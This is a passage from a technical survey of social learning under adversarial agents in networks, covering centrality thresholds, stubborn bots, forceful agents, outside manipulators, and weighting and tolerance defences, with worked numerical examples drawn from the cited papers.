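Agents that distort their likelihoods with a floor of 0.005 succeed when their share exceeds a threshold, which was 0.208 for sensors with p = 0.8 and 0.293 for p = 0.9. On a ring or a line, four misleading agents therefore succeed at p = 0.8 and fail at p = 0.9, wherever they sit. In the star, four outer agents fail even at p = 0.8, while a single agent at the centre succeeds at both values.

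In the star network simulated by Ntemos and colleagues, the centre and three outer agents were misleading, which is the most damaging arrangement of four. Together they hold 21/43 of the centrality, or 0.49, compared with 4/15, or 0.27, if all agents had equal influence. That is why raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 let the random network learn the true hypothesis but not the star. With this floor, the star would have needed sensors that are right about 99.4 per cent of the time.

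*Social Learning Under Inferential Attacks* (Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues, 2020), an earlier conference paper, reports the same pattern with a floor of 0.001 and p = 0.95 for the better sensors. The threshold formula gives 0.17 at p = 0.8 and 0.30 at p = 0.95, so a share of about 0.27 is enough to drive the random network to the false hypothesis in the first case but not in the second, while 0.49 is enough for the star in both. At p = 0.9, this lower floor would have put the threshold at 0.24, and the random network would probably have gone to the false hypothesis as well. Neither paper tests a star with an honest centre. The formula predicts that at p = 0.8 and a floor of 0.005 such a star would withstand four misleading outer agents, although four were enough to drive the random network to the false hypothesis.

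### Where counting links goes wrong

The shortcut fails as soon as agents weight their neighbours unequally or attention runs one way. Golub and Jackson work out a star in which every follower gives the leader a share w of its attention and keeps the rest, while the leader gives away a share d in total, spread evenly over the followers. The leader's centrality is

w / (w + d)

The three valve sensors are an example. B and C each give A 0.4 of their attention and A gives away 0.2, so A's share of the influence is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), the two thirds found earlier. This share does not depend on the number of followers. A leader with a thousand followers who each give it 1 per cent of their attention still has half of all the influence if it gives away only 1 per cent of its own.

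An agent can also be central with few listeners. In another of Golub and Jackson's examples, the agents stand in a line. Each gives most of its attention to the agent before it and a small share δ to the agent after it, except that the first agent gives the larger share to itself. Only one other agent listens to the first agent directly. But each agent is (1 − δ)/δ times as central as the next, so with δ = 0.1 the first agent has about 89 per cent of the centrality however long the line is. Counting listeners would therefore not reveal that the first agent's position is dangerous.

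### Networks that grow

A single agent does not always matter less in a larger network. Golub and Jackson studied agents who each receive one noisy estimate of some number at the start and then only average opinions. The estimates are independent and correct on average. As the network grows, the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the largest individual influence shrinks to zero. With two-way links and equal weights, this means that the largest number of links held by any agent must become negligible compared with the total. A growing ring meets this condition, but a growing star does not, because the centre's centrality in a star of K agents is K/(3K − 2), which never falls below one third.

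The condition works because, when no agent has much influence, the final opinion averages over many independent honest errors, which cancel out by the law of large numbers. Misleading agents err in the same direction, so averaging over more of them doesn't reduce the error.

Part of the guarantee carries over to agents that keep receiving data. Suppose the number of misleading agents is fixed and the evidence each can contribute per round is capped. Their total centrality is at most their number times the largest individual centrality, so it shrinks to zero as the network grows and eventually drops below the threshold. This also requires that the honest agents' evidence, weighted by centrality, doesn't shrink to zero, as it would if only a handful of agents had informative sensors. The condition doesn't protect against a fixed proportion of misleading agents. For example, 30 per cent of the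 agents on a ring have 30 per cent of the centrality, however large the ring is.

Measuring an agent's influence by its position assumes that everyone averages their neighbours' opinions. Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks*, point out that one "bot" that never changes its opinion brings everyone in a finite connected network to that opinion, even if every agent's influence was tiny before the bot replaced one of them. An agent that averages but perceives its neighbours' opinions with a slight bias can also move the consensus to any value, because it adds the bias again in every round.

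Amir and colleagues propose a small change to the averaging rule. An agent keeps its earlier opinion if it differs from its neighbours' current average by no more than a small tolerance. Otherwise it moves toward the average only until the gap equals the tolerance. Ordinary averaging passes on every small shift in opinion, but this rule doesn't, so a bot's influence dies out with distance. They prove that agents beyond a certain radius from every bot come close to the truth with high probability. Under this rule, an agent's distance from a bot matters rather than how central the bot is.

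The proof covers networks in which every agent has a limited number of neighbours and the number of agents within r steps grows slowly with r, as on a grid. It does not cover large stars or other networks where a few steps reach nearly everyone. It also assumes that each agent has a single estimate at the start, so it does not show how well the rule would work if false evidence arrived in every round.

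### Weights that equalise influence

If unequal centrality makes the network vulnerable, the obvious defence is to choose combination weights that give every agent the same centrality. This happens when the weights each agent receives sum to one, as the weights it gives do. Such a weight matrix is called doubly stochastic. Setting uₖ = 1/K for every agent in the centrality equation, uⱼ = Σₖ aⱼₖ · uₖ, makes the right-hand side 1/K times the sum of the weights that agent j receives. That sum is one, so both sides equal 1/K.

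Agents can find weights of this kind without a map of the network. Under the Metropolis rule, one of the rules listed in *Diffusion Adaptation over Networks* (2012), two neighbours j and k give each other the weight

aⱼₖ = 1 / max(nⱼ, nₖ)

and each agent keeps whatever attention is left over. The weight is the same in both directions, so what an agent gives to others it also gets back from them.

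In the star, every link involves the centre, whose n is 15, so every link has weight 1/15. The centre divides its attention as before, but each outer agent now gives the centre 1/15 of its attention instead of a half, and keeps 14/15. The four misleading agents' share of the centrality drops from 0.49 to 0.27. At p = 0.9 and a floor of 0.005, this is slightly below the threshold of 0.293, so the star that converged on the false hypothesis in the simulation should now converge on the true one. At p = 0.8 the threshold is 0.208, and the defence fails. Equal weights can remove the advantage of a good position, but not the advantage of having more misleading agents or of exaggerating the evidence.

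Metropolis weights also slow communication. With equal weights on neighbours, differences between the outer agents' log-belief ratios halve in every averaging step. With Metropolis weights they shrink by a fifteenth per step, so halving them takes about ten steps. *Exact Diffusion for Distributed Optimization and Learning* (2017) compares the two weightings on a network of 20 agents, 18 of which listen only to themselves and the two hubs. Its agents worked together to fit a least-squares model rather than to choose a hypothesis. Metropolis weights mixed their information only slightly better than no exchange, and equal weights converged almost three times as fast, even with the step size tuned separately for each.

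### When the central agent has the best data

So far all the agents have had equally good sensors. Suppose instead that the star's centre has a sensor with p = 0.9 and the fourteen outer agents have poor ones with p = 0.6. If everyone is honest and weights neighbours equally, the network gathers 0.67 nats a round, and the centre contributes 0.61 nats of that.

Now let somebody wire the centre's sensor backwards. The network loses the centre's 0.61 nats and receives 0.61 nats of false evidence as well, so the total falls by twice that amount, from +0.67 to −0.56. In general, when agent k turns from honest to misleading, the drift towards the truth falls by

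uₖ · (Dₖ + Fₖ)

which is largest for an agent that is both central and well informed. A strategy of putting the best sensor in the middle makes the network fast while that sensor works and easy to turn when it doesn't.

Metropolis weights do not stop the centre of this star from misleading the network. They reduce its centrality to 1/15, but its backward sensor still contributes 0.117 nats a round toward the false hypothesis, while the fourteen honest agents together contribute 0.076 toward the true one. The network could withstand this only if the centre, its best-informed member, had at most 4.4 per cent of the centrality, which is less than an equal share.

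When nobody is misleading, the defence slows learning considerably, reducing the honest network's rate from 0.67 to 0.19 nats a round. Molavi (2013), in *Essays on Learning in Social Networks*, studied this trade-off for a version of linear averaging. If some agents' data are better than others' for telling every pair of hypotheses apart, learning is fastest when the best-informed agents are the most central, and making centralities more equal slows it down. Molavi draws a real-world parallel with a study by Banerjee and colleagues of 43 villages in southern India, where more people joined a microfinance programme if the first villagers to hear of it were central.

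The result reverses if every agent has some information that no one else can replace. Learning is then limited by the hypothesis that takes longest to rule out, and if only an agent with low centrality can rule it out, everyone has to wait for that agent's evidence. In this case, learning is fastest when the agents with the best data are the least central, and more equal centralities speed it up. But irreplaceable information is a serious weakness when agents may mislead. If the only agent who can distinguish the truth from some false hypothesis starts falsifying its data, no honest evidence against that hypothesis remains. The threshold theorem then implies that any amount of false evidence is enough to mislead the network, even if it comes from the least central agent.

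As the comparison with a central office showed, how fast agents' beliefs converge is a poor guide to how often they decide wrongly. In *Optimal Combination Policies for Error Exponent Maximization in Social Learning*, Hu, Kayaalp and Sayed (2025) looked for the centralities that make the probability of a wrong decision fall fastest among honest agents. They found that the best policy balances the informative agents instead of favouring the best informed. When the data are Gaussian, the likelihoods are correct and the variance is the same under each hypothesis, equal centrality is optimal. In their simulation of ten agents, doubly stochastic weights, which give every agent equal centrality, produced fewer errors than weights that made centrality unequal.

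The same holds for valve-type sensors, even of mixed quality. In the star with one good sensor and fourteen poor ones, the formula gives an exponential rate of decline in the error probability of 0.80 per round with equal centralities and 0.58 with the centre at 15/43. So the defence makes this network's decisions more reliable, although its beliefs move less than a third as fast. The good sensor does not need extra centrality because each of its readings already has a larger log-likelihood ratio.

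This argument depends on agents knowing how good their own data are. Hu and colleagues also simulated agents whose observations contained extra noise that their likelihoods ignored, so the noisiest agents overstated their evidence. For the false hypothesis that was hardest to rule out, the best policy gave agents with little extra noise ten times the centrality of those with a lot, and it made fewer errors than equal weights did. *Diffusion Adaptation over Networks* similarly warns that weights based only on links can degrade performance when noise varies across the network. But setting better weights requires knowing which agents are noisy, and a misleading agent has an incentive to appear reliable.

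### Can agents rely on the weights?

Metropolis weights need less information, but they depend on how many links each neighbour reports having. A misleading centre can claim to have only one. Each outer agent then gives it a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/15, which returns the star to the centralities it had without the defence. The outer agents cannot easily detect the lie because they communicate only with the centre.

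Because each agent has equal influence, the misleading side can also gain influence by inventing agents. If it adds one fictitious outer agent to the star and feeds it a copy of another misleading agent's readings, it controls five of the sixteen agents. Its share of the influence rises to 0.31, which is enough to steer the network to the false hypothesis at p = 0.9.

Even when agents report their links truthfully, an agent can still gain influence by giving itself more weight, which its neighbours cannot control. Suppose the centre reports its fourteen links truthfully, so that every outer agent gives it the correct weight of 1/15, but it gives the outer agents only a tenth of its own weight in total instead of fourteen fifteenths. By Golub and Jackson's formula for the star, its centrality rises from 0.07 to 0.40. The less weight it gives the others, the closer its centrality comes to one.

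## What if the misleading agents never listen?

The misleading agents considered so far average their neighbours' beliefs, so evidence from honest agents changes their beliefs too. A stubborn agent gives all its weight to its own belief. If it is the only agent that does so, and everybody else hears it directly or through intermediaries, it has all the centrality.

Suppose the three valve sensors have stopped taking readings and only average their opinions, with the weights given earlier. Sensor C, whose centrality was 1/6, becomes stubborn. A gives C's opinion a weight of only 1/10 and B gives it none, yet both end up with C's opinion. In the long run, the gap between their opinions and C's shrinks by about 8 per cent a round, so it halves roughly every nine rounds. If A were stubborn instead, the gap would shrink by 40 per cent a round. A stubborn agent's position determines only how soon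 the others adopt its opinion.

The proof by Amir and colleagues traces opinions back to their sources with a random walk. The walk starts at any agent and repeatedly steps to one of the agents that the current agent listens to, with probability equal to the combination weight. The starting agent's opinion after t rounds is the average of the initial opinions of the agents the walk could reach in t steps, weighted by the chance of reaching each. The walk cannot leave a stubborn agent, because that agent listens only to itself. In a finite connected network with one stubborn agent, the walk eventually reaches it with probability one, so every agent's opinion converges to the stubborn agent's. With two stubborn agents of different opinions, each other agent settles on an average of the two, weighted by the chance that a walk from that agent ends at each.

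### Forceful agents who still listen

This result depends on the agent never listening at all. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi (2009), in *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks*, studied "forceful" agents, who influence others disproportionately but occasionally take something in. Each of n agents starts with one number as its belief, and the truth is the average of all these numbers. Agents then meet in random pairs. When agent i seeks out agent j, one of three things happens:

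- both adopt the average of their two beliefs;
- j influences i, who keeps a weight of at most one half on its own belief and takes the rest from j, while j doesn't change;
- neither changes.

Agent j is forceful if, in a meeting with at least one agent i, it can pull i's belief toward its own without changing its own belief. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that even forceful agents sometimes learn from somebody. Under this assumption, all agents reach a consensus with probability one. The consensus value is random because it depends on the order of the meetings, but its expected value is a weighted average of the starting beliefs. Without forceful agents, every weight is 1/n and the consensus is the truth.

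Even a little listening greatly reduces a forceful agent's influence. Suppose 100 agents all meet equally often and one of them is forceful. An agent that seeks it out moves halfway to its belief, while the forceful agent keeps its own belief. When the forceful agent seeks out someone else, both adopt the average of their beliefs. From the model's equations, the forceful agent's expected weight works out to 2/101, twice that of any other agent, whereas its weight would be one if it never changed its belief.

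For a general network, Acemoglu and colleagues bound the distance between the expected weights πₖ and equal weights:

√( Σₖ (πₖ − 1/n)² ) ≤ (1/n) · Σ pᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ / (1 − λ₂)

pᵢⱼ is the probability that i seeks out j rather than somebody else, and αᵢⱼ is the probability that j then influences i, so the sum measures the total forceful influence. The denominator is the spectral gap, in which λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix that would describe the averaging if nobody were forceful. The gap is large when opinions mix quickly and small when the network is split into clusters with few links between them. A forceful agent in a well-mixed network hears from the whole society before its own view has spread far, whereas one in a clustered network hears mostly from agents it has already influenced, so little moderates its view.

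The bound is more useful for identifying which features matter than for estimating how much they matter. In the example with 100 agents, it allows a distance of 0.99, but the actual distance is 0.01. Acemoglu and colleagues infer from the bound that misinformation vanishes in large, well-connected networks if the number of forceful agents and the total influence of each stay fixed. That inference requires the spectral gap to stay above some fixed positive number as the network grows. But only one pair meets at a time in this model, so the gap can't exceed 1/(n−1). The conclusion is right for the fully linked network, where the forceful agent's weight shrinks to zero, but the bound doesn't prove it.

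A network-wide bound also does not account for where the forceful agents are. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two versions of a six-agent network in which a single link joins two clusters of three. If a forceful agent influences its neighbour across that link, each member of its own cluster has a weight of 0.21 and each member of the other has 0.125. If it influences a neighbour inside its own cluster instead, its weight is 0.20, the neighbour's is 0.14, and the other four keep their fair share of 1/6. In the first version, even the members of the forceful agent's cluster who have no forceful links gain influence, because their beliefs affect the forceful agent's belief before it influences the other cluster.

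This model counts the forceful agents' own starting beliefs as part of the truth, so these agents are given too much weight rather than lying. Acemoglu and colleagues explicitly exclude agents who know the truth and argue for something else.

### Does new evidence rescue the truth?

If the honest agents keep collecting data, one might expect them to outweigh an agent that only repeats itself. Suppose valve sensor A is stubborn and reports the same belief every round, with a log-belief ratio of −r. Sensor B has p = 0.8, keeps taking readings and averages geometrically:

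λ_B(t) = 0.6 · [ λ_B(t−1) + x_B(t) ] − 0.4 · r

In every round B replaces 40 per cent of its accumulated evidence with A's fixed view, so its log-belief ratio stops growing and fluctuates around 1.25 − r. If A assigns the false hypothesis a probability above about 0.78, B leans towards that hypothesis on average, however long it collects correct data. If A assigns it a lower probability, B leans towards the truth but never becomes certain of it.

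A stubborn agent can do more damage if it also claims to be accumulating evidence. *Local non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents* (Vial and Subramanian, 2019) models bots that do this. The honest agents estimate a true value v between 0 and 1, such as the relative merit of two election candidates. Each keeps a count of evidence for 1 and a count of evidence for 0, and its estimate is the first count divided by the sum of both. Each round, it receives a signal that is 1 with probability v and 0 otherwise, and adds one to the matching count. It then updates both counts by giving a weight of 1 − η to its own and η to the average of those of the agents and bots it follows. The bots follow nobody. Their count for 1 is always zero, and their count for 0 grows as fast as an honest agent's could.

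The outcome depends on how long the process runs, T rounds, and on the density of bots, 1 − p. This density is the average share of bots among the sources an agent follows, with agents who have many followers counting for more. Vial and Subramanian let the network grow, with T growing and p possibly changing along with it, and prove that the estimate of a randomly chosen agent tends to

- v, the truth, if T(1−p) tends to zero;
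- v · (1 − e⁻ᵐ)/m, with m = ηT(1−p), if T(1−p) tends to a positive number;
- 0, the bots' view, if T(1−p) tends to infinity.

They explain the three cases with a backward random walk like the one above. At each step the walk moves to a source with probability η, and that source is a bot with probability 1 − p. The chance that the walk avoids bots for s steps is therefore about e^(−η(1−p)s). This is also the share of honest signals in the evidence that entered the network s rounds ago and has now reached the agent, and the rest is the bots' zeros. Averaging this share over rounds 0 to T gives the middle formula.

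Recent honest signals reach an agent nearly undiluted, but the bots replace more of the evidence the longer it circulates, so fresh evidence helps only for a while. The table shows the formula's estimate as a fraction of the true value for η = 0.9.

| Rounds | 1 source in 10 is a bot | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.66 |

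When the density of bots is 1 in 100, the network switches to the false hypothesis after around 100 rounds. The bots would hardly affect an election that ends after ten rounds of discussion, but they would win a debate that lasts a thousand. Bots that never listen eventually win however few they are, whereas in the threshold theorem for misleading agents that listen, extra time only makes the eventual winner clearer.

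Vial and Subramanian describe the change as sudden, with agents knowing the truth at time (1−p)^(−0.99) and having forgotten it by (1−p)^(−1.01). At a density of 1 in 100, those times are about rounds 95 and 105, and under the formula the estimate falls only from 0.67 to 0.65 of the true value between them. The change is sudden only in the limit, when bots are so rare that the two times lie far apart.

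The theorem also requires a random network in which chance decides who follows whom once each agent's number of followers and number of sources are fixed. T may grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of agents, so that each agent hears from only a vanishing fraction of the network. If agents typically follow two others, 100 rounds would require a network of more than 10⁶⁰ agents. The figures for 100 rounds therefore illustrate the formula, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them for any real network.

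### Where stubborn agents do most damage

Vial and Subramanian also asked which honest agents a limited number of bots should attach themselves to. A good target is both influential, measured by how many others follow it, and susceptible, because it has few sources and so gives each bot a larger share of its attention. An agent with only one of these traits is a poor target.

They tested this by simulating their learning rule on four real networks, from a file-sharing network with 6,301 members to a blogging platform with 4.8 million. The true value was 0.5, and bots supplied 0.25 per cent of the links over which agents received opinions. For most of the 101 rounds, placing bots according to their theory, which weighs influence against susceptibility, pushed the average estimate lower than placing them by either factor alone. This method also beat placement by PageRank, a centrality measure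 that uses the full map of the network, although it used only the numbers of followers and sources. The results were similar when bots supplied between 0.06 and 1 per cent of the links.

The bot density and the final estimate were closely correlated on all four networks, which suggests that the density matters well beyond the random networks the theorem covers. The networks were real, but the agents followed the model's rule, so the tests don't show that actual users would respond to bots this way.

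### Groups that are heard but do not hear

A whole group can be stubborn toward outsiders even if its members listen to one another. A newspaper's staff, for example, may argue freely among themselves and take in new facts every day without ever hearing from their readers. *Social Learning over Weakly-Connected Graphs* (Salami, Ying and Sayed, 2016) studies networks in which "sending" groups influence "receiving" groups but are not influenced by them. The senders may be entirely honest, but the truth each sending group learns may not hold for the receivers, as when a national paper reports correctly on a housing market that differs from the local one.

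Salami and colleagues use linear averaging and first assume that the receivers' own data can't distinguish their truth from the senders' truths. Each receiver ends up with a weighted mixture of the senders' beliefs, where each sender's weight is its total influence over all paths to that receiver. In their three-agent example, a receiver gives weights of 0.1 and 0.2 to two senders and 0.7 to itself. It ends up with a belief of 1/3 in the first sender's hypothesis, 2/3 in the second's and zero in its own truth. The large weight it gives itself slows convergence but doesn't change these final beliefs. Different receivers generally end up with different mixtures, so they disagree permanently.

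If the receiver's data contradict the senders, its belief never settles. Each reading pulls the belief towards the hypothesis its own data support, and each averaging step pulls it back towards the senders' beliefs. The senders don't fully control the receiver, but it doesn't learn the truth either.

Under geometric averaging, every receiver becomes certain of a single hypothesis, and its own data have no effect on which one, as Matta, Bordignon and colleagues proved in *Interplay between Topology and Social Learning over Weak Graphs* (2019). The senders' log-belief ratios grow without limit as they collect data, while a receiver's readings add only a bounded amount on average because they lose weight as outside opinions replace them. Under linear averaging, a sender's belief can't exceed one, so a receiver's data can still make a difference.

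The receiver adopts the hypothesis with the smallest total misfit to the senders' data, with each sender weighted by its long-run influence on that receiver. This can be a hypothesis that nobody promotes. Matta and colleagues give an example with three hypotheses, under which the data have a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −Δ, 0 or +Δ. One sending group's data have mean −Δ and the other's have mean +Δ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such distributions is half the squared difference of their means, so if the first group has a share w of the influence on a receiver, the misfits are

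- 2Δ² · (1 − w) for the hypothesis −Δ;
- Δ²/2 for the hypothesis 0;
- 2Δ² · w for the hypothesis +Δ.

The receiver adopts the first group's hypothesis only if w is above 0.75, and the second group's only if w is below 0.25. Between those values, it becomes certain of hypothesis 0, although no sender's data support that hypothesis. In one simulation, the first group had three times as many members as the second. Three receivers adopted the first group's hypothesis, but a fourth, which got 64.5 per cent of its influence from that group, became certain of the middle hypothesis.

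A misleading group can therefore keep receivers from the truth without winning them over. If the truth is −Δ and the first group reports it honestly, a rival group with just over a quarter of the influence is enough to make the receiver certain of 0. But if the truth is 0, two misleading groups pulling in opposite directions can still let the receiver reach the right answer.

### Adversaries with competing aims

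In that example the rival groups don't react to each other. Jalan and Papachristou (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries*, let any number of agents choose what to misreport, each with its own goal. They use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which everyone is partly stubborn. Agent i has a permanent inner opinion sᵢ and expresses an opinion zᵢ that minimises

a · (zᵢ − sᵢ)² + (1 − a) · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ)²

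This cost rises when the agent's expressed opinion departs from its inner opinion and when it disagrees with its neighbours. The agent is more attached to its own view when a is higher, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of its link to j. A strategic agent pretends to have a different inner opinion, which it chooses to minimise its true cost once everyone's expressed opinions have settled. Jalan and Papachristou show that the Nash equilibria, in which no strategic agent can lower its cost by changing only its own pretended opinion, are the solutions of a set of linear equations.

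An example with two linked agents shows the effect of competition. Suppose their inner opinions are +1 and −1, with a = 1/2 and a link of strength 1. If both are honest, they express +0.33 and −0.33. If only the first is strategic, it pretends its inner opinion is +1.4, which moves the expressed opinions to +0.60 and −0.20 and lowers the first agent's cost. If both are strategic, they pretend to hold +1.5 and −1.5 and express +0.50 and −0.50. The average expressed opinion is again zero, but the gap between the agents is 50% larger than when both are honest, and both have a higher cost.

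Jalan and Papachristou define the price of misreporting as the total cost with misreporting divided by the total cost without it. For this pair, it is 1.41. Their worst-case bound, which covers networks where every agent is strategic and has the same a, is 54 here, so it is very loose.

They also computed equilibria on three real networks: 548 Twitter users who discussed an election in Delhi, 556 Reddit users and 1,490 political blogs. Making only the most central 1 per cent of agents strategic (six people on Twitter) could change polarisation and disagreement by several orders of magnitude. But adding more strategic agents sometimes reduced disagreement, because their efforts partly offset one another. Manipulation generally had less effect when agents were more attached to their inner opinions. These results show that rival manipulators can push a network's opinions further apart even if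 they leave the average unchanged. They don't measure error, because the model has no true hypothesis.

### Averaging with a tolerance

The averaging rule of Amir and colleagues is a defence against stubborn agents. An agent averages everything it hears, including the extreme reports that some other procedures throw out, but ignores any difference between its own value and that average that is smaller than a set tolerance. Suppose agents in a long line each listen to the two beside them, and all have settled on the correct value of 0.5. One then becomes a bot that always announces 1. Under ordinary averaging, the whole line would drift to 1. With a tolerance of 0.005, the agent next to the bot moves to 0.905, the fifth to 0.625 and the ninth to 0.505. The tenth stays at 0.5 because its neighbours' average is now 0.5025, which is within the tolerance.

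In a "granular" version, agents can hold only opinions from a fixed list. Each agent adopts the listed value nearest to its neighbours' average, and a tie goes to the value closer to its earlier opinion. If the list is 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, the same bot moves its nearest neighbours to 0.8 and the next ones to 0.6, while everyone beyond them stays at 0.5. Majority voting is the coarsest version, with only 0 and 1 on the list.

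Amir and colleagues prove a guarantee for agents far from every bot. With a small enough tolerance, it reaches any desired accuracy and probability of success. If the number of bots is limited, the number of unprotected agents doesn't grow with the network. The guarantee holds even if every honest agent misperceives its neighbours' opinions by up to 90 per cent of the tolerance.

The proof has two stages. In the first, which covers a limited number of rounds, the rule stays close to ordinary averaging because the two can drift apart by at most the tolerance in each round. This gives an agent enough time to pool many independent estimates. The second stage uses the squared differences between neighbours' opinions in successive rounds, summed over the network with less weight on links further from that agent. Whenever the agent's opinion changes, the sum falls by at least a fixed multiple of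 the change. The sum can't go below zero, so once it is small, the agent's opinion can change only a little more. Bots don't invalidate this argument, because an opinion that never changes can't increase the sum.

This protection makes agents less accurate, because they stop adjusting while small differences remain. They come close to the truth but may not reach it. A smaller tolerance makes them more accurate but lets the bot affect agents further away. On the line, cutting the tolerance to a quarter doubles that distance. For a tolerance of 0.005, the proof uses a radius of more than 200 steps, much larger than the one in the example.

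The guarantee doesn't cover bots that make up a fixed share of a growing network. The rule would still help on the line. If one agent in a hundred were a bot, placed at random, about 83 per cent of the honest agents would have no bot within nine steps and would keep the correct value. The random networks of Vial and Subramanian are less favourable because the number of agents within reach multiplies with every step, which is too fast for the proof to work.

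## Can an outsider mislead a network whose members are all honest?

An outsider can mislead a network without joining it, by feeding false news to members who then share their conclusions in good faith. *When Is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?* (Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2022) studies an outside party, such as a firm or a government, that chooses at the start which agents to target and then mixes false signals into their news. The outsider gains one unit for every agent that finally acts on the false hypothesis and pays a fixed cost for every agent it targets. A few informed agents know the truth and never change their minds, which makes them stubborn agents like the bots discussed earlier, except that they spread the truth.

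The outsider's power depends on going unnoticed, because the other agents take all the information they receive at face value. The sender in *Persuading Agents in Opinion Formation Games* (2025) also tries to shape a network's opinions, but it must announce in advance how its signals will depend on the truth. The agents account for that announcement when they apply Bayes' rule, so the sender can withhold information but cannot pass off a false signal as an ordinary one.

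### When false news outweighs real news

In the model of Mostagir and colleagues, each uninformed agent k updates its belief in the truth, μₖ, by the rule

μₖ(t+1) = qₖ · bₖ(t+1) + Σⱼ aⱼₖ · μⱼ(t)

where bₖ is the belief the agent would hold if it applied Bayes' rule to its own news and listened to nobody. The weight on its own news, qₖ, and the combination weights aⱼₖ add up to one. This is linear averaging, but not quite the rule of Jadbabaie and colleagues, in which an agent applies Bayes' rule to its current belief, neighbours' views included. Here the agent keeps a separate account of its own news, which its neighbours' views never correct.

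If real signals are right with probability 0.7, then on average seven out of ten favour the truth and three favour the false hypothesis, so four false signals are enough to balance the two. An isolated agent therefore becomes certain of the false hypothesis if false signals arrive at more than 0.4 times the rate of real ones. In general, if real signals are right with probability p, false signals must arrive at more than 2p − 1 times the rate of real ones. False signals then make up more than (2p − 1)/2p of all the signals the agent receives, which is also the share of centrality that misleading agents needed when they reported the false signal in every round.

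Mostagir and colleagues assume that the outsider exceeds this rate for every agent it targets. In the long run bₖ is then 0 for a targeted agent and 1 for any other agent with informative news. (Agents whose news is uninformative give it no weight.)

### Limiting beliefs and DeGroot centrality

Once the bₖ have settled, so do the beliefs. Write M for the matrix with aⱼₖ in row k and column j, and treat an informed agent as one with q = b = 1 that listens to nobody. The limiting beliefs satisfy μ = q∘b + Mμ, where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and therefore

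μ = (I − M)⁻¹ (q∘b)

with I the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + M + M² + …, which adds up influence over paths of every length.

The random walk that traced opinions back to stubborn agents gives the same answer if, at each step, it can also stop at the current agent's own news with probability q. Agent k's belief in the truth is the probability that a walk starting at k stops at an informed agent or at an untargeted agent's news. Its belief in the false hypothesis is the probability that the walk stops at a targeted agent's news. Mostagir and colleagues call this second probability k's DeGroot centrality, but it measures how exposed k is to the outsider, not how much influence k has, and it depends on which agents are targeted.

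Take three agents. Agent 1 gives weight 0.4 to its own news, 0.4 to agent 2 and 0.2 to agent 3, who knows the truth. Agent 2 gives 0.4 to its own news and 0.6 to agent 1. In the limit,

μ₁ = 0.4·b₁ + 0.4·μ₂ + 0.2

μ₂ = 0.4·b₂ + 0.6·μ₁

If the outsider targets both uninformed agents, b₁ and b₂ are zero. Substituting the second equation into the first gives μ₁ = 0.2/0.76 = 0.26, and then μ₂ = 0.16. The two agents' DeGroot centralities are 0.74 and 0.84. If the outsider targets only agent 2, the beliefs in the truth are 0.79 and 0.47, and if it targets only agent 1, they are 0.47 and 0.68. The agents disagree forever because each keeps drawing on its own news.

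In the end, agents act on the truth only if their belief in it exceeds a cut-off, which depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. The outsider has to target each agent it wants to mislead when the cut-off is 0.5, but when it is 0.75, targeting agent 1 also misleads agent 2.

### Why moderate societies are the most exposed

Mostagir and colleagues asked what happens when everybody shifts weight between their own news and their neighbours' views. The table shows the results for the three agents, with the proportions among neighbours held fixed. Each entry gives agent 1's and agent 2's belief in the truth.

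| Weight on own news | Outsider targets both | Outsider targets agent 1 only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.79 and 0.76 | 0.87 and 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 and 0.16 | 0.47 and 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.07 and 0.01 | 0.18 and 0.84 |

Suppose the cut-off is 0.75 and each target costs the outsider 1.2. At a weight of 0.05, the informed agent's view dominates and the outsider can turn nobody. At 0.4, targeting agent 1 brings both agents below the cut-off, so the outsider gains 2 at a cost of 1.2. At 0.8, it could still turn both, but it would need two targets, and their cost of 2.4 exceeds the gain of 2, so it stays away. The outsider therefore manipulates only the society that weighs news and neighbours moderately.

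Mostagir and colleagues prove that if the cut-off is above 0.75, every network with an informed agent and an uninformed agent not directly linked to any informed one has some cost per target that produces this pattern. With lower cut-offs, exposure may simply rise as agents put more weight on their own news. Self-reliant societies are also safe only if targets are expensive. If a target cost 0.9 in the example, the outsider could pay 1.8 to turn both self-reliant agents and still make a profit. When the outsider targets everyone, those two agents hold the worst beliefs in the table.

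### Does scepticism help?

An agent that distrusts its news source can give its news less weight and rely more on its neighbours. In an extension of the model, agents share a level of trust in their news and multiply the weight on it by that level. Mostagir and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the original model with smaller weights on own news, so the table still applies. If the self-reliant agents with weight 0.8 trust their news only half as much, their weight falls to 0.4 and the outsider can mislead both at a profit. Much stronger distrust, enough to lower the weight to 0.05, would protect them.

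One agent's scepticism can also backfire. Suppose agent 1 ignores its own news while agent 2 still gives its news a weight of 0.4. If the outsider targets only agent 2, agent 1's belief in the truth falls from 0.79 to 0.56, because it ignores real news and relies more on a misled neighbour. If the outsider targets both, the same scepticism raises agent 1's belief from 0.26 to 0.56. When targeting an agent costs the outsider almost nothing, it targets everyone, and more scepticism then always improves beliefs.

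This scepticism is crude because agents average their prior suspicions and never test them against the news. *Learning in a Post-Truth World* (Mostagir and Siderius, 2022) considers agents who use Bayes' rule to reason about misinformation. Messages arrive once, and the agents know how much of the news is misinformation but not which side most of it supports. In one example, a quarter of all messages are misinformation, 64 per cent of it favours the false hypothesis, and real messages are right 60 per cent of the time, so 54 per cent of all messages favour the truth. Agents who take everything at face value follow this majority and learn the truth. Bayesian agents notice that the same split would appear if the other hypothesis were true and only 4 per cent of the misinformation supported it. They find both explanations equally likely, so they keep their initial opinions.

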